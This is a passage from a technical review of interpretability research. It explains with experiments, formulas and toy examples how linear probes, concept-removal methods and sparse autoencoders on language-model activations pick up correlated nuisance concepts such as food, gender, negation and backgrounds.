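| Service, food | 0.966 / 0.979 | 9 / 8 | 0.54–0.83 / 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, gender | 0.998 / 0.998 | 65 / 61 | 0.09–0.42 / 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative sentiment, negation | 0.992 / 0.994 | 45 / 60 | 0.03–0.12 / 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative sentiment, first person | 0.993 / 0.994 | 27 / 49 | 0.11–0.22 / 0.06–0.25 |

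For the Qwen detector at the top of the first range, rewriting only what a review says about the food moves the "service" score 83% of the way from one class to the other. Swapping the gendered words in the biographies moves the occupation score by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Negation has a weak effect throughout. The median placebo edit moves scores by 0.01 to 0.06, so the smallest negation effects are hard to tell from the effect of rewording.

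At 90% agreement, a margin of 0.01 is fairly loose. As with the invented scores, only 1% of the pairs that determine the AUROC compare a positive text without the nuisance with a negative text that has it, so a detector could get all of these wrong and lose only 0.01. Among Qwen's service detectors within 0.01 of the best, conflict scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.69, so some did worse than chance at judging the service when the reviewer felt the opposite way about the food.

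A slightly higher AUROC does not reliably indicate lower sensitivity to the nuisance either. Klein took the detectors that scored within 0.05 of the best and ranked them by AUROC and by $\text{CF}_N$. The correlation between the two rankings varied from −0.61 for Gemma on restaurant reviews to +0.38 for Gemma on biographies. It was also negative for both models on negation, so in some settings the more accurate detectors tended to be less sensitive to the nuisance. A researcher with a new pair of concepts would not know whether to expect this. The exact correlations deserve little weight because many of the detectors differ only in a single training option.

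Testing the target more thoroughly does not show which detectors also respond to food. When crowdworkers changed a review's opinion of the service, the score of every near-best detector moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap, about as far as it should. These detectors' sensitivity to food, however, ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the detectors had good convergent validity, but their discriminant validity varied widely.

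How serious this is depends on how strongly the concepts correlate in ordinary text. In BiasBios, 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women, so training at 90% agreement is realistic. In the restaurant reviews, 80% of those that praise the service also praise the food, and 73% of those that criticise the service also criticise the food, so agreement falls between the 70% and 90% conditions. Near-best Qwen detectors had sensitivities of 0.15 to 0.54 with 70% agreement in training, compared with 0.46 to 0.89 at 90%. The highest sensitivities therefore come from a stronger correlation than a researcher would find in a random sample of restaurant reviews.

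### First person and negation

The two Amazon pairs have the same reviews and target and differ only in the nuisance variable, so comparing them helps separate the effect of confounded training texts from the effect of links already present in the network.

Klein found that detectors trained at 90% agreement depended more on first person than on negation. Median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. If the detectors mainly picked up links that the network had learned from natural text, they should depend more on negation, which appears in 64% of ordinary negative reviews and 30% of positive ones. First person appears about equally often in both (66% and 68%).

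This comparison makes the difference look larger than it is. Even after balanced training, negation edits moved scores slightly in the opposite direction from what confounding predicts. Most of this movement came from removing negations. Changing "not good" to "bad" probably makes the opinion sound harsher, which raises a score for negative sentiment even though the edit removes the nuisance. Relative to each nuisance's own balanced baseline, confounded training added 0.11 to 0.16 for first person and 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. So the detectors learned a nuisance with no natural link to sentiment at least as readily as one with a strong link. The network's associations might still contribute in other cases, but a confounded training set is enough to produce the effect without them.

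### After balanced training

At 50% agreement, the nuisance does not help a detector classify the training texts. For the biographies and both Amazon pairs, the near-best detectors then had sensitivities between −0.08 and 0.08. On restaurant reviews, the sensitivities of Qwen's near-best detectors still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28.

Klein traces this remainder to the overlap between the network's directions for the two opinions. To see how an overlap has this effect, suppose that

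$$h = T u + N v + \varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the true direction of the target, $v$ is that of the nuisance, both have length 1, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. In balanced data, the nuisance is equally common with and without the target, so it cancels out of the difference of means, which leaves $w = u$. The method has found exactly the right direction. But flipping $N$ adds $v$ to the activation and changes the score by $u \cdot v$, while flipping $T$ changes it by $u \cdot u = 1$. Therefore

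$$\text{CF}_N = u \cdot v$$

which is the cosine similarity of the two directions. If they overlap, even the true direction gives a score that responds to the nuisance, and so acts as a proxy. To avoid this, a detector would have to use only the part of $u$ that is perpendicular to $v$.

Klein simulated this set-up in 256 dimensions. With balanced training, the sensitivity of the standard detectors rose by 0.83 to 0.87 as the overlap increased, while their AUROC changed by at most 0.03. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine between the service and food directions was 0.65 to 0.83. This geometry predicted the food sensitivity of the difference-of-means detectors with an average error of 0.11. Linear probes picked up much less of the overlap, since training can tilt a probe away from the food direction when that improves classification.

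Individual reviews' scores also moved more than the averages show. For Qwen after balanced training, the median signed sensitivity to food was 0.07, but the median absolute sensitivity was 0.25, so edits raised some reviews' scores and lowered others'. Placebo edits moved scores by 0.06, but they changed less of the text than the crowdworkers' edits did, so part of the 0.25 may be due only to how much text was rewritten.

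### Choosing a better detector

Counterfactual edits take a lot of work, so Klein tried easier ways to choose among the detectors, using separate development texts labeled for both concepts. The default is to choose the detector with the highest AUROC, and the alternative is to choose the one with the highest conflict score.

The study also added 35 nuisance-erased probes to the pool. Before training each one, it removed two directions from every activation. The first is the average activation of texts with the nuisance minus the average of texts without it, computed only over texts that have the target. The second is the same difference computed over texts that lack the target. Comparing only texts with the same target label keeps the correlation between the concepts out of these directions. This matters because Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for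 Concept Removal and Detection* that erasing a direction found by an ordinary probe can damage the concept one wants to keep.

The table gives the sensitivity of the chosen detector on the test texts after training at 90% agreement, again with Qwen first.

| Target and nuisance | Highest AUROC | Highest conflict score | Highest conflict score, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
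| Surgeon or nurse, gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Negative sentiment, negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Negative sentiment, first person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

Among the standard detectors, choosing by conflict lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. With the erased probes included, the reduction was at most 0.007, and an erased probe was selected every time. Selecting for low leakage among detectors close to the best AUROC worked less reliably. It raised sensitivity to negation from 0.04 to 0.07 in Qwen and 0.06 in Gemma.

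Combining erasure and selection lowered sensitivity most for the service detectors, where it had been highest, but did not eliminate it. The output of the best service detector in Qwen still moves a third of the way to the other class when only the food changes.

The loss in AUROC can be larger. An appendix covers online comments, with toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. Every near-best detector had a conflict score below 0.5, so it usually ranked harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. When erased probes were available, choosing by conflict score reduced Qwen's sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.15 but also lowered AUROC by 0.034. In a variant that used only standard detectors and the last token's activation instead of the average, sensitivity fell from 0.67 to 0.09 and AUROC fell by 0.156.

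The detectors relied more on the nuisance in these comments. When the agreement rate dropped from 90% to 50%, the best AUROC for toxicity in Qwen fell from 0.932 to 0.829, whereas for surgeons and nurses it fell only from 0.998 to 0.995. If a network represents the target clearly, a detector can stop using the nuisance and lose almost no accuracy. Otherwise, giving up the nuisance makes the detector visibly less accurate on confounded data, which a researcher may be reluctant to accept if she reports accuracy.

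### What the edits can miss

All of this depends on edits that are supposed to change only one thing, and even people find such edits difficult. When a crowdworker had to make a CEBaB review complain about noise, they changed "this is a HOTEL restaurant" to "this is an extremely loud restaurant", which also removed the mention of the hotel.

Klein's two judges often disagreed, mainly because one was much stricter, but requiring both to accept an edit made the filter conservative. On restaurant reviews, where human labels exist, 94% of the edits they accepted were correct, compared with 83% of all the edits they judged. They also rejected half of the correct edits. When Klein planted errors in edits that had already passed, at most 10% of the edits with a reversed opinion passed again.

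Two further language models read a sample of the accepted edits and still rated 12% to 22% of the negation edits as wrong, compared with 2% to 14% of the first-person edits. The size of the food effect depends on the filter, and it reaches 1.15 when every edit is counted, accepted or not. The main comparison does not change, because choosing by conflict with erased probes reduced sensitivity for all four pairs in both models under every filter.

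The gender edits have a different limitation, which De-Arteaga and colleagues noted for their own version of the test. Swapping the pronouns in a biography shows what a classifier would predict with the other set of words, but not what it would predict if the person were of the other gender, since that person might have written a different biography. After they deleted names and pronouns, a classifier still predicted the subject's gender with 65% to 68% accuracy in a sample balanced by occupation and gender. Klein's edits would not change the output of a surgeon detector that relied on these subtler cues, so the range of 0.09 to 0.42 may understate the detector's dependence on gender.

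Each result also covers only a nuisance variable that the researcher thought to test. A service detector could pass the food test and still respond to the price of the meal. Campbell and Fiske considered this limit unavoidable for psychological tests, because researchers can show that a measure differs from traits B and C but never that it differs from all other traits. They added that some comparisons are too easy to be very informative. For example, a test of social poise is easy to distinguish from aesthetic interests, but the important comparison is with leadership.

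All the detectors in the study compute linear scores from the activations of two fairly small models. Klein did not test nonlinear probes or sparse autoencoder features.

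## How a linear probe takes up a correlated concept

A toy network with two concepts is enough to explain why a probe trained on confounded data responds to both. The common rules for training probes all put weight on the correlated concept, though for different reasons.

Suppose the network represents positive sentiment, the target, along one axis of its activation space and science, the nuisance, along another axis at right angles. The true directions don't overlap, so any mixing in the probe must come from training. Let $T$ and $N$ now be $+1$ when a sentence has the corresponding concept and $-1$ when it doesn't, with each value equally common. The training correlation $r$ is then the average of $T \times N$. Each activation has two coordinates, a target reading close to $T$ and a nuisance reading close to $N$. A perfect sentiment probe would have the direction $(1, 0)$. The numbers in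 the next three examples are illustrative.

### Difference of means

Among positive sentences, the average target reading is 1 and the average nuisance reading is $r$. Among the others, the averages are $-1$ and $-r$. Subtracting one mean from the other gives

$$w = (1, r) - (-1, -r) = 2\,(1, r)$$

At 90% agreement, $r$ is 0.8 and the learned direction is $(1, 0.8)$, which is 39 degrees from the true one. Flipping the nuisance moves the score 80% as far as flipping the target does. In a simulation with perpendicular directions, Klein found a sensitivity of about 0.75 at this agreement rate.

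This does not depend on noise. If both readings were exact, the target reading alone would classify every sentence correctly, but the difference of means would still include the nuisance. It would also separate the two groups perfectly, like Klein's invented score $T + \alpha N$.

### Least squares

Least squares chooses the weights $w_T$ and $w_N$ that make the score as close as possible to $T$, measured by the average squared error. Let the target reading be $T$ plus noise with variance $s$, and the nuisance reading be $N$ plus independent noise with variance $t$. The best weights satisfy

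$$(1+s)\,w_T + r\,w_N = 1, \qquad r\,w_T + (1+t)\,w_N = r$$

and solving these two equations gives

$$w_T = \frac{1 + t - r^2}{(1+s)(1+t) - r^2}, \qquad w_N = \frac{rs}{(1+s)(1+t) - r^2}$$

The nuisance weight is zero only if $r$ or $s$ is zero. Unlike the difference of means, least squares gives a correlated concept no weight when the target reading is exact. When that reading is noisy, the nuisance reading contains extra information about the target, so the best prediction uses it.

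With $r = 0.8$, $s = 1$ and $t = 0.1$, the network represents science much more clearly than sentiment. The denominator is $2 \times 1.1 - 0.64 = 1.56$, and the weights are about 0.29 on the target and 0.51 on the nuisance, so the "sentiment" probe relies mostly on science. If the noise is normally distributed, this mixed probe correctly classifies 92% of sentences like the training ones, compared with 84% for a probe that uses only the target reading. On sentences where the two concepts are independent, the mixed probe drops to 63% and the other stays at 84%. The optimisation worked correctly, because the mixed probe is the better predictor on data like the training data.

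### Maximum margin

A maximum-margin probe applies when a straight boundary can separate the two groups perfectly. Among all such boundaries, training picks the one whose distance to the nearest example, the margin, is largest. Suppose the sentences lie at four points:

| Sentence | Position | Distance, target only | Distance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, about science | $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 1.41 |
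| Positive, not about science | $(3, -1)$ | 3 | 1.41 |
| Not positive, not about science | $(-1, -1)$ | 1 | 1.41 |
| Not positive, about science | $(-3, 1)$ | 3 | 1.41 |

The target reading alone separates the groups with a margin of 1. Weighting both readings equally, along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives the largest possible margin, $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). The probe therefore gives the nuisance as much weight as the target, even though the target alone is enough to classify every example correctly.

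Most linear probes minimise cross-entropy, which partly resembles all three rules. On balanced data and starting from zero weights, the first gradient descent step is exactly along the difference of means. If noise makes the groups overlap, the weights converge to values that depend on how noisy each reading is, much as in least squares. If the groups are perfectly separable, scaling up weights that separate them always lowers the cross-entropy, so the weights never converge, but under plain gradient descent their direction slowly approaches the maximum-margin one.

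Perfect separation is common because activations have so many entries. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested 148 concepts, and all were separable in the training images because each activation had far more entries than there were images. They also point out that optimisers with adaptive step sizes, such as Adam, can reach quite different directions. A penalty on large weights stops the drift.

### The lemma of Kumar, Tan and Sharma

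Critics of probing had long argued that a probe will use a correlated concept if this improves its accuracy. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues first proved, as a lemma about probes, that this can happen when there is no accuracy to gain. They built on a narrower result about classifiers that Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur had published the year before. The lemma has five premises:

1. The activations are fixed and disentangled, meaning that some coordinates depend only on the target and the rest only on the nuisance.
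2. The target's coordinates alone separate its labels perfectly with a straight boundary.
3. The activations are centred, so the boundary passes through the origin.
4. Take the clean probe, the best maximum-margin probe that uses only the target's coordinates, and find the training examples nearest its boundary. The nuisance coordinates alone can sort these examples by their target label.
5. Training maximises the margin.

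Under these premises, the trained probe always has some non-zero weight on the nuisance coordinates.

The proof starts from the clean probe and tilts it slightly toward the nuisance, keeping the total length of the weights the same. If the target's share of the weights is $\alpha$, the nuisance's share is $\sqrt{1 - \alpha^2}$. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.99 reduces the target's contribution by 1% but raises the nuisance's share from 0 to 0.14. In the four-point example, the nearest sentences move from a distance of 1 to 1.13. The conflicting sentences move closer, from 3 to 2.83, but are still farther away than the nearest ones. The margin has therefore grown, so training cannot select the clean probe.

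The first two premises are the most favourable possible for the probe, and real activations rarely meet them. The fourth matters most. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the target has only one coordinate, the probe uses the nuisance if and only if this premise holds. Moving the conflicting sentences in the example from $(\pm 3, \mp 1)$ to $(\pm 1, \mp 1)$ violates the premise, and the best nuisance weight becomes zero. The result depends on whether conflicting examples lie near the boundary, not on how many there are.

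The lemma sets no minimum size for the weight, so a negligible one would satisfy it. The fourth premise is also easy to meet with hundreds of nuisance coordinates and only a few dozen nearest examples, because some combination of coordinates will almost always sort those examples, even without any correlation. Experiments are needed to measure how much a real probe relies on the nuisance.

### Removing a concept with a faulty probe

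Researchers also use probes to remove concepts. To stop a classifier from using a person's gender, for example, they can train a probe for gender, delete its direction from every activation, and repeat until no new probe can detect gender. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection. If the probe's direction also contains a concept they want to keep, they delete part of that concept too.

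Suppose a researcher wants to erase sentiment from the four-point example and keep science. The maximum-margin probe for sentiment has the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Deleting this direction sends both $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ to the origin, so positive science sentences become indistinguishable from non-positive sentences about other topics. A second round deletes the only direction left.

Kumar and colleagues tested the procedure on four datasets:

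| Dataset | Task to keep | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, inferred from wording and location |
| Synthetic text | Does the text contain number words? | Length of the text |

They first trained a classifier for each task on examples in which the unwanted concept had only one value, such as tweets by women only. The classifier could not have learned to use that concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. They then froze the classifier and applied the removal method to data in which the task label and the concept agreed at various rates.

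The classifier's accuracy fell to chance on MultiNLI and below 60% on the two Twitter datasets at every agreement rate except 50%. On the synthetic text, it fell to chance at all rates, and faster at higher ones. Retraining the classifier after each deletion made the drop smaller, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% when agreement was above 80%.

Stopping the removal early doesn't solve the problem. On the synthetic text with 80% agreement, the classifier ignored length before the removal. When accuracy first dropped, the removal had already made the classifier depend on length, and changing a text's length moved its output by about 25 percentage points.

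The real datasets test the lemma less directly than they seem to. The lemma is about a concept that the network represents clearly, and in these removal tests only the synthetic text was built to meet that condition. On the real datasets, at 50% agreement, a new probe found the unwanted concept with only about 50% accuracy. The activations therefore contained little trace of the concept, and a probe trained on correlated data had almost nothing to use except the task.

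The probe's accuracy rose with the agreement rate, although the concept was still missing from the activations. A researcher with correlated data could therefore conclude that a network represents gender when it represents only something that predicts gender. Amnesic probing, which removes a concept and takes any loss of accuracy on a task as a sign that the network was using it, could also mislead her. The frozen classifiers lost accuracy even though they had never used the concept.

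Kumar and colleagues also examined adversarial removal, which trains the network itself to prevent a probe from predicting the concept. On MultiNLI this reduced the classifier's reliance on negation words but did not eliminate it, and on the Twitter datasets it made no significant difference. When they started with a classifier that did not rely on the concept, adversarial training made it do so. Probe accuracy is a poor measure of removal because, even after perfect removal, a probe can use the task's own features to predict the concept as often as the task and concept labels agree.

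Later experiments confirmed that removing a concept does more damage as its correlation with the task rises. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) reports this for several removal methods on a language model that had not been trained on the unwanted concept, which was two exclamation marks at the end of a sentence. The paper proposes estimating the directions for the task and the concept together.

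Newer methods calculate the direction to delete instead of training a probe. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) compared two of them, LEACE and SAL, with their own method, SPLICE. All three guarantee that no linear classifier can predict the concept after the deletion, but only SPLICE also preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. As task and concept became more correlated, LEACE and SAL removed more of that covariance, and SPLICE kept more accuracy than they did.

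SAL, LEACE and SPLICE were also used on language models to remove stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, all three largely removed the effect of a profession's stereotype score, but they also weakened the effect of its factual score. A one-unit rise in the factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. This factor fell to 3.5 after SAL, 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLICE.

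Holstege and colleagues prove that the choice among these methods makes no difference if one then refits a linear classifier without a penalty on large weights. All three delete the same direction, which for a concept with two values is the difference of means. In correlated data that direction is $(1, r)$, and deleting it from the toy network leaves only $N - rT$. It is uncorrelated with $T$ in the training data, as guaranteed, but flipping $T$ still changes it. Klein's nuisance-erased probes avoid this by estimating the direction only among texts that share the other label.

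### Image probes and their backgrounds

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also examined what their probes had learned from a late layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. The misaligned probes, trained on the ordinary probes' mistakes, had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with the ordinary ones. The probes for sink and toilet, which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of only 0.44 with each other. For the concept car, images generated to match the ordinary probe contained road and vegetation as well as car parts. Subtracting the component that the ordinary probe shared with the misaligned one made the road and vegetation much less prominent.

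A separate test that doesn't depend on selecting mistakes used objects cut out of the test images and placed on random backgrounds without the concept, so that a pasture no longer helped to identify a horse. The test also included a segmentation probe, which learns from masks marking where the object is.

| Probe | Original images | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 55.1% |
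| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Segmentation probe | 63.3% | 59.0% |

Chance is 50%, so the linear probe lost most of its advantage over guessing. Only 16% of its positive evidence came from the object itself, and the rest came from other parts of the image.

These drops are probably an upper limit on how much the probes rely on backgrounds. A horse pasted onto an unrelated scene is unlike anything in ResNet50's training data, so part of the drop may occur because the network represents the horse less clearly. Even the segmentation probe, which had the least reason to use the background, reached only 59%. The ordinary probes did capture part of their concepts. Moving activations along the dog direction raised the network's probability for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most unrelated classes.

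### Language proficiency across nine corpora

Many correlated concepts change at once when a probe moves to a new collection of texts. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) looked for a general representation of how well a person writes in a foreign language. They used 6,049 learner essays from nine corpora in seven languages, graded on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2, with the top two levels merged.

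The study trained five kinds of probe on seven embedding models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, taking activations from every fifth layer. Three kinds were linear, and two were small neural networks that could also learn curved boundaries. The study tested the probes in two conditions, one using a random 20% of the essays and the other using a whole corpus left out of training.

Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement with the human grades and 0 for chance agreement, and it penalises large errors more than small ones. The average kappa fell by about 35%, from 0.587 on the random split to 0.379 on new corpora. The best probe on the random split, a small neural network on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scored 0.740 there but 0.473 on new corpora. Neither larger models nor nonlinear probes prevented the loss.

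A probe could make a fair guess at an essay's grade just by recognising which language it is written in. In the Italian corpus, 775 of the 806 essays are at A2 or B1, while 373 of the 488 essays in one of the English corpora are at B2 or above. Essay topic is another possible cue the probe could have learned, because examiners set different tasks for different levels.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan attribute the loss to such corpus-specific correlations, but they did not test which ones the probes used. Some of the loss would occur even with a perfect detector, because the corpora define the grades differently. Some average three raters' judgements, one converts a crowd's pairwise comparisons into grades, and one uses the level of the course the learner attended. Kappa also tends to be lower when nearly all the essays have one of two grades, as in the Italian corpus, even if the errors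 are no larger.

The paper's baseline, which predicted grades only from essay length, sentence length and word length, gives a rough idea of how much these problems matter. Its score fell from 0.446 to 0.336 on a new corpus, or about 25%, and the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Most of what the activations had added to these three measurements therefore did not carry over.

### More data and balanced labels

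One could object that these problems come from small or unbalanced datasets, and that collecting more examples or using equal numbers of positives and negatives would fix them.

More data reduces the random error in the difference of means but does not remove the nuisance weight, which comes from the correlation. With exact readings and a correlation of 0.8, the estimated weight is centred on 0.8 instead of zero, however many sentences are used. The estimate is typically off from 0.8 by about 0.06 with 50 sentences per class, and by about 0.006 with 5,000. The least-squares weights likewise converge to the values in the formula.

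The objection is stronger for probes that can separate the groups perfectly. A larger sample contains more conflicting examples, and once some of them lie close to the boundary, the fourth premise of the lemma can fail. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues increased the training set from 10 to 250 images per class and found that linear probes kept improving on both random and original backgrounds, while the difference of means did not. They explain that if a background feature appears in 99 of 100 positive images, the one exception barely changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it.

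Balancing the target's labels does not remove the correlation. Suppose one sentence in ten is positive, and 90% of the positive sentences are about science, compared with 10% of the others. Discarding negatives at random until the classes are equal changes neither percentage. The difference of means stays the same because it depends only on the averages within each class, and the correlation coefficient rises from 0.62 to 0.80. Klein and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues both used balanced target labels and still found strong reliance on other concepts. Using equal numbers of true and false statements does not protect the truth probes discussed later either.

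Making all four combinations of target and nuisance equally common sets $r$ to zero, which removes the nuisance weight from the difference of means and from least squares. It would not change the maximum-margin probe in the four-point example, because that probe depends only on where the points are, and copying a sentence adds no new point. Klein's linear probes were trained with a penalty on large weights, which keeps training away from the maximum-margin solution, and most of their reliance on the nuisance disappeared when it agreed with the target 50% of the time.

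Reweighting requires labels for the nuisance concept and enough examples of every combination of nuisance and target concepts. The Italian proficiency corpus has only two essays above B1, so a probe trained on the reweighted data would learn everything about advanced Italian from those two.

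## How a sparse autoencoder mixes correlated concepts

A linear probe puts weight on a nuisance concept when this helps it fit the labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains without labels, but it can still mix correlated concepts in a single feature. Its training minimises reconstruction error, and when two concepts tend to occur together, a feature that combines them can reconstruct activations better than a feature for either one alone. This happens if the SAE has too few features, or if too few can be active at once.

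### One feature for two concepts

Chanin and colleagues analysed the smallest possible case, an SAE with one feature and a network with two concepts. Concept 2 occurs only with concept 1, as physics occurs only with science. The concepts' true directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation is $d_1$ for the 30% of inputs that contain only concept 1, $d_1 + d_2$ for the 10% that contain both, and zero for the remaining 60%.

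This SAE has no biases, and it uses one direction $u$ of length 1 for both encoding and decoding. If $u$ lies at an angle $\theta$ from $d_1$, then

$$u = \cos\theta \, d_1 + \sin\theta \, d_2$$

The feature's value is $u \cdot h$, the rebuilt activation is $(u \cdot h)\,u$, and the squared error is $\|h\|^2 - (u \cdot h)^2$. For an input with concept 1 alone, this is $1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$. For an input with both, it is $2 - (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 = 1 - \sin 2\theta$. Weighting each error by its frequency gives the loss:

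$$L(\theta) = 0.3 \sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A pure feature for concept 1 ($\theta = 0$) has a loss of 0.100, all from inputs containing concept 2, which the feature does not capture. Tilting the feature slightly toward $d_2$ lowers the second term roughly in proportion to the angle but raises the first only in proportion to the angle's square, so a small tilt always reduces the loss. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.070 at about 17°, where $\tan 2\theta = 2 \times 0.1/0.3$. The best feature therefore responds to concept 2 about 30% as strongly as to concept 1. If the frequencies are swapped, so that 10% of inputs contain concept 1 alone and 30% contain both, the best angle is 40°, and the loss falls from 0.300 to 0.046.

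An SAE trained on the researcher's press releases and court reports would mix concepts even more thoroughly. Positive sentiment and science occur together in 41% of her sentences, and each occurs alone in 9%. If the SAE has only one feature for both concepts, the best direction for that feature is halfway between theirs, at 45° to each. Without noise, the feature would have an AUROC of 0.98 as a detector of either concept.

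### Four relations between two concepts

Chanin and colleagues also trained one-feature SAEs, now with biases and separate encoder and decoder weights, on 50-dimensional synthetic activations. Concept 1 was present in 25% of inputs, and they varied how often concept 2 accompanied it. The correlations in the table follow from those frequencies.

| Relation | Concept 2 when 1 is present | Concept 2 when 1 is absent | Correlation | What the feature contains besides concept 1 |
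|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | Nothing |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | 0.40 | Some of concept 2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.13 | Some of concept 2, unless the sparsity penalty is high |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.11 | A negative amount of concept 2 |

In the hierarchical case, the feature's cosine similarity with $d_2$ was about a quarter of its similarity with $d_1$. The formula for the simpler SAE gives a ratio of 0.24 at these frequencies, so the extra weights and biases had little effect on the ratio.

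They do matter when the concepts are independent. The decoder's bias (its constant vector) had moved to 0.2 times $d_2$, the average amount of concept 2 in the data. Once this average is subtracted, the rest of concept 2 is unrelated to concept 1, so mixing it into the feature would not help.

The sparsity penalty increases with a feature's activity, so it prevents mixing only if mixing makes the feature more active. This happens when the correlation is positive, because a feature with some of concept 2 in its encoder also switches on for inputs that contain only concept 2. The mixture appeared at a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and disappeared at 0.1, although Chanin and colleagues note that raising the penalty works only if the correlation is weak enough. In the hierarchical case, concept 2 never occurs alone, so the mixed feature is active on the same inputs as the pure one, and a higher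 penalty doesn't remove the mixture. A higher penalty doesn't help with a negative correlation either, because a negative amount of concept 2 in the encoder never switches the feature on.

Negative correlations may be the more common problem, since most pairs of subjects in a large collection of text rarely appear together. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) suggest in *Sparse but Wrong* that a feature for French poetry could include a negative component of the Harry Potter direction.

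### Hedging and absorption

Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "feature hedging." It happens when an SAE lacks the capacity to represent correlated concepts separately and reduces its reconstruction error by combining parts of several in one feature. Hedging can look like feature absorption, a fault researchers had already described, but it has a different cause.

Absorption occurs when the SAE has a feature for each concept and one concept contains the other. For example, an SAE might have a feature for American cities that is active for most of them but not for New York or Detroit, which have features of their own. An SAE with two features shows why training produces this. Suppose an input contains both a general concept and a specific one. If the features point along the concepts' true directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, both are active with value 1, and their total activity is 2. But the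 second feature could instead point along $d_1 + d_2$ and represent both concepts by itself. With directions of length 1, its value would be $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both arrangements reconstruct the input perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty.

In absorption, the general feature keeps a pure decoder direction, but its encoder gains a negative amount of the specific concept, which switches the general feature off when the specific feature is active. Hedging adds about the same amount of the correlated concept to both encoder and decoder. Used as a detector, an absorbed feature for American cities would miss some of them, while a hedged one would also respond, more weakly, to things that often appear in the same texts.

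*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures absorption with a spelling task, in which the general concept is the first letter of a word. It compares SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, and finds more absorption in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer features active at once. Hedging gets worse with fewer features, so changing an SAE's size reduces one fault but worsens the other.

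Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word absorption differently, for several specific concepts such as apple, banana and pear that collapse into a single feature for fruit. Suppose each concept's direction consists of a shared part and a separate part of length $\alpha$, and $k$ of the concepts are present. If each active feature costs $\lambda$, separate features cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error, while one shared feature costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared feature is therefore cheaper when

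$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

In 12 of 16 settings, SAEs trained on synthetic data switched roughly where the formula predicts. This outcome resembles hedging, but the sparsity penalty causes it, so it can happen even if the SAE has room for every concept.

### Nested SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training the first few features to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, up to the full set. A general feature in the smallest group cannot leave gaps for specific features outside it to fill, because the group has to reconstruct the activation without them. However, the smallest group is itself a very narrow SAE, and Chanin and colleagues show that it hedges.

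Absorption adds a negative amount of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder, and hedging adds a positive amount. Researchers tried to make the two cancel by varying how much the inner group's loss counted relative to the full SAE's. In a synthetic model with one general concept and three equally common specific ones, the SAE recovered the true directions almost perfectly at a weight of 0.25. When the three specific concepts accompanied the general one 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise left the most common concept slightly hedged and the rarest slightly absorbed.

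Chanin and colleagues then trained nested SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with groups of 128 to 32,768 features. When each group's loss had about 75% of the weight of the next larger group's, the SAE did better than both an ordinary SAE and an unweighted nested one on three of the benchmark's measures. Heavier weights on the inner groups did better on a measure of how well an SAE separates two entangled concepts, such as profession and gender, but the researchers could not fully explain why.

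### Hedging in language models

In language models, where the true directions are unknown, Chanin and colleagues had to detect hedging indirectly. They reasoned that if an existing feature contains part of a concept that has no feature of its own, adding a feature for this concept should remove that part. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 new features and trained both versions on another 250 million. For each of the $L$ original features, let $\delta_i$ be the difference between its decoder directions in the two versions. The hedging degree is then

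$$\frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \Big( \|P_{\text{new}}\, \delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{random}}\, \delta_i\| \Big)$$

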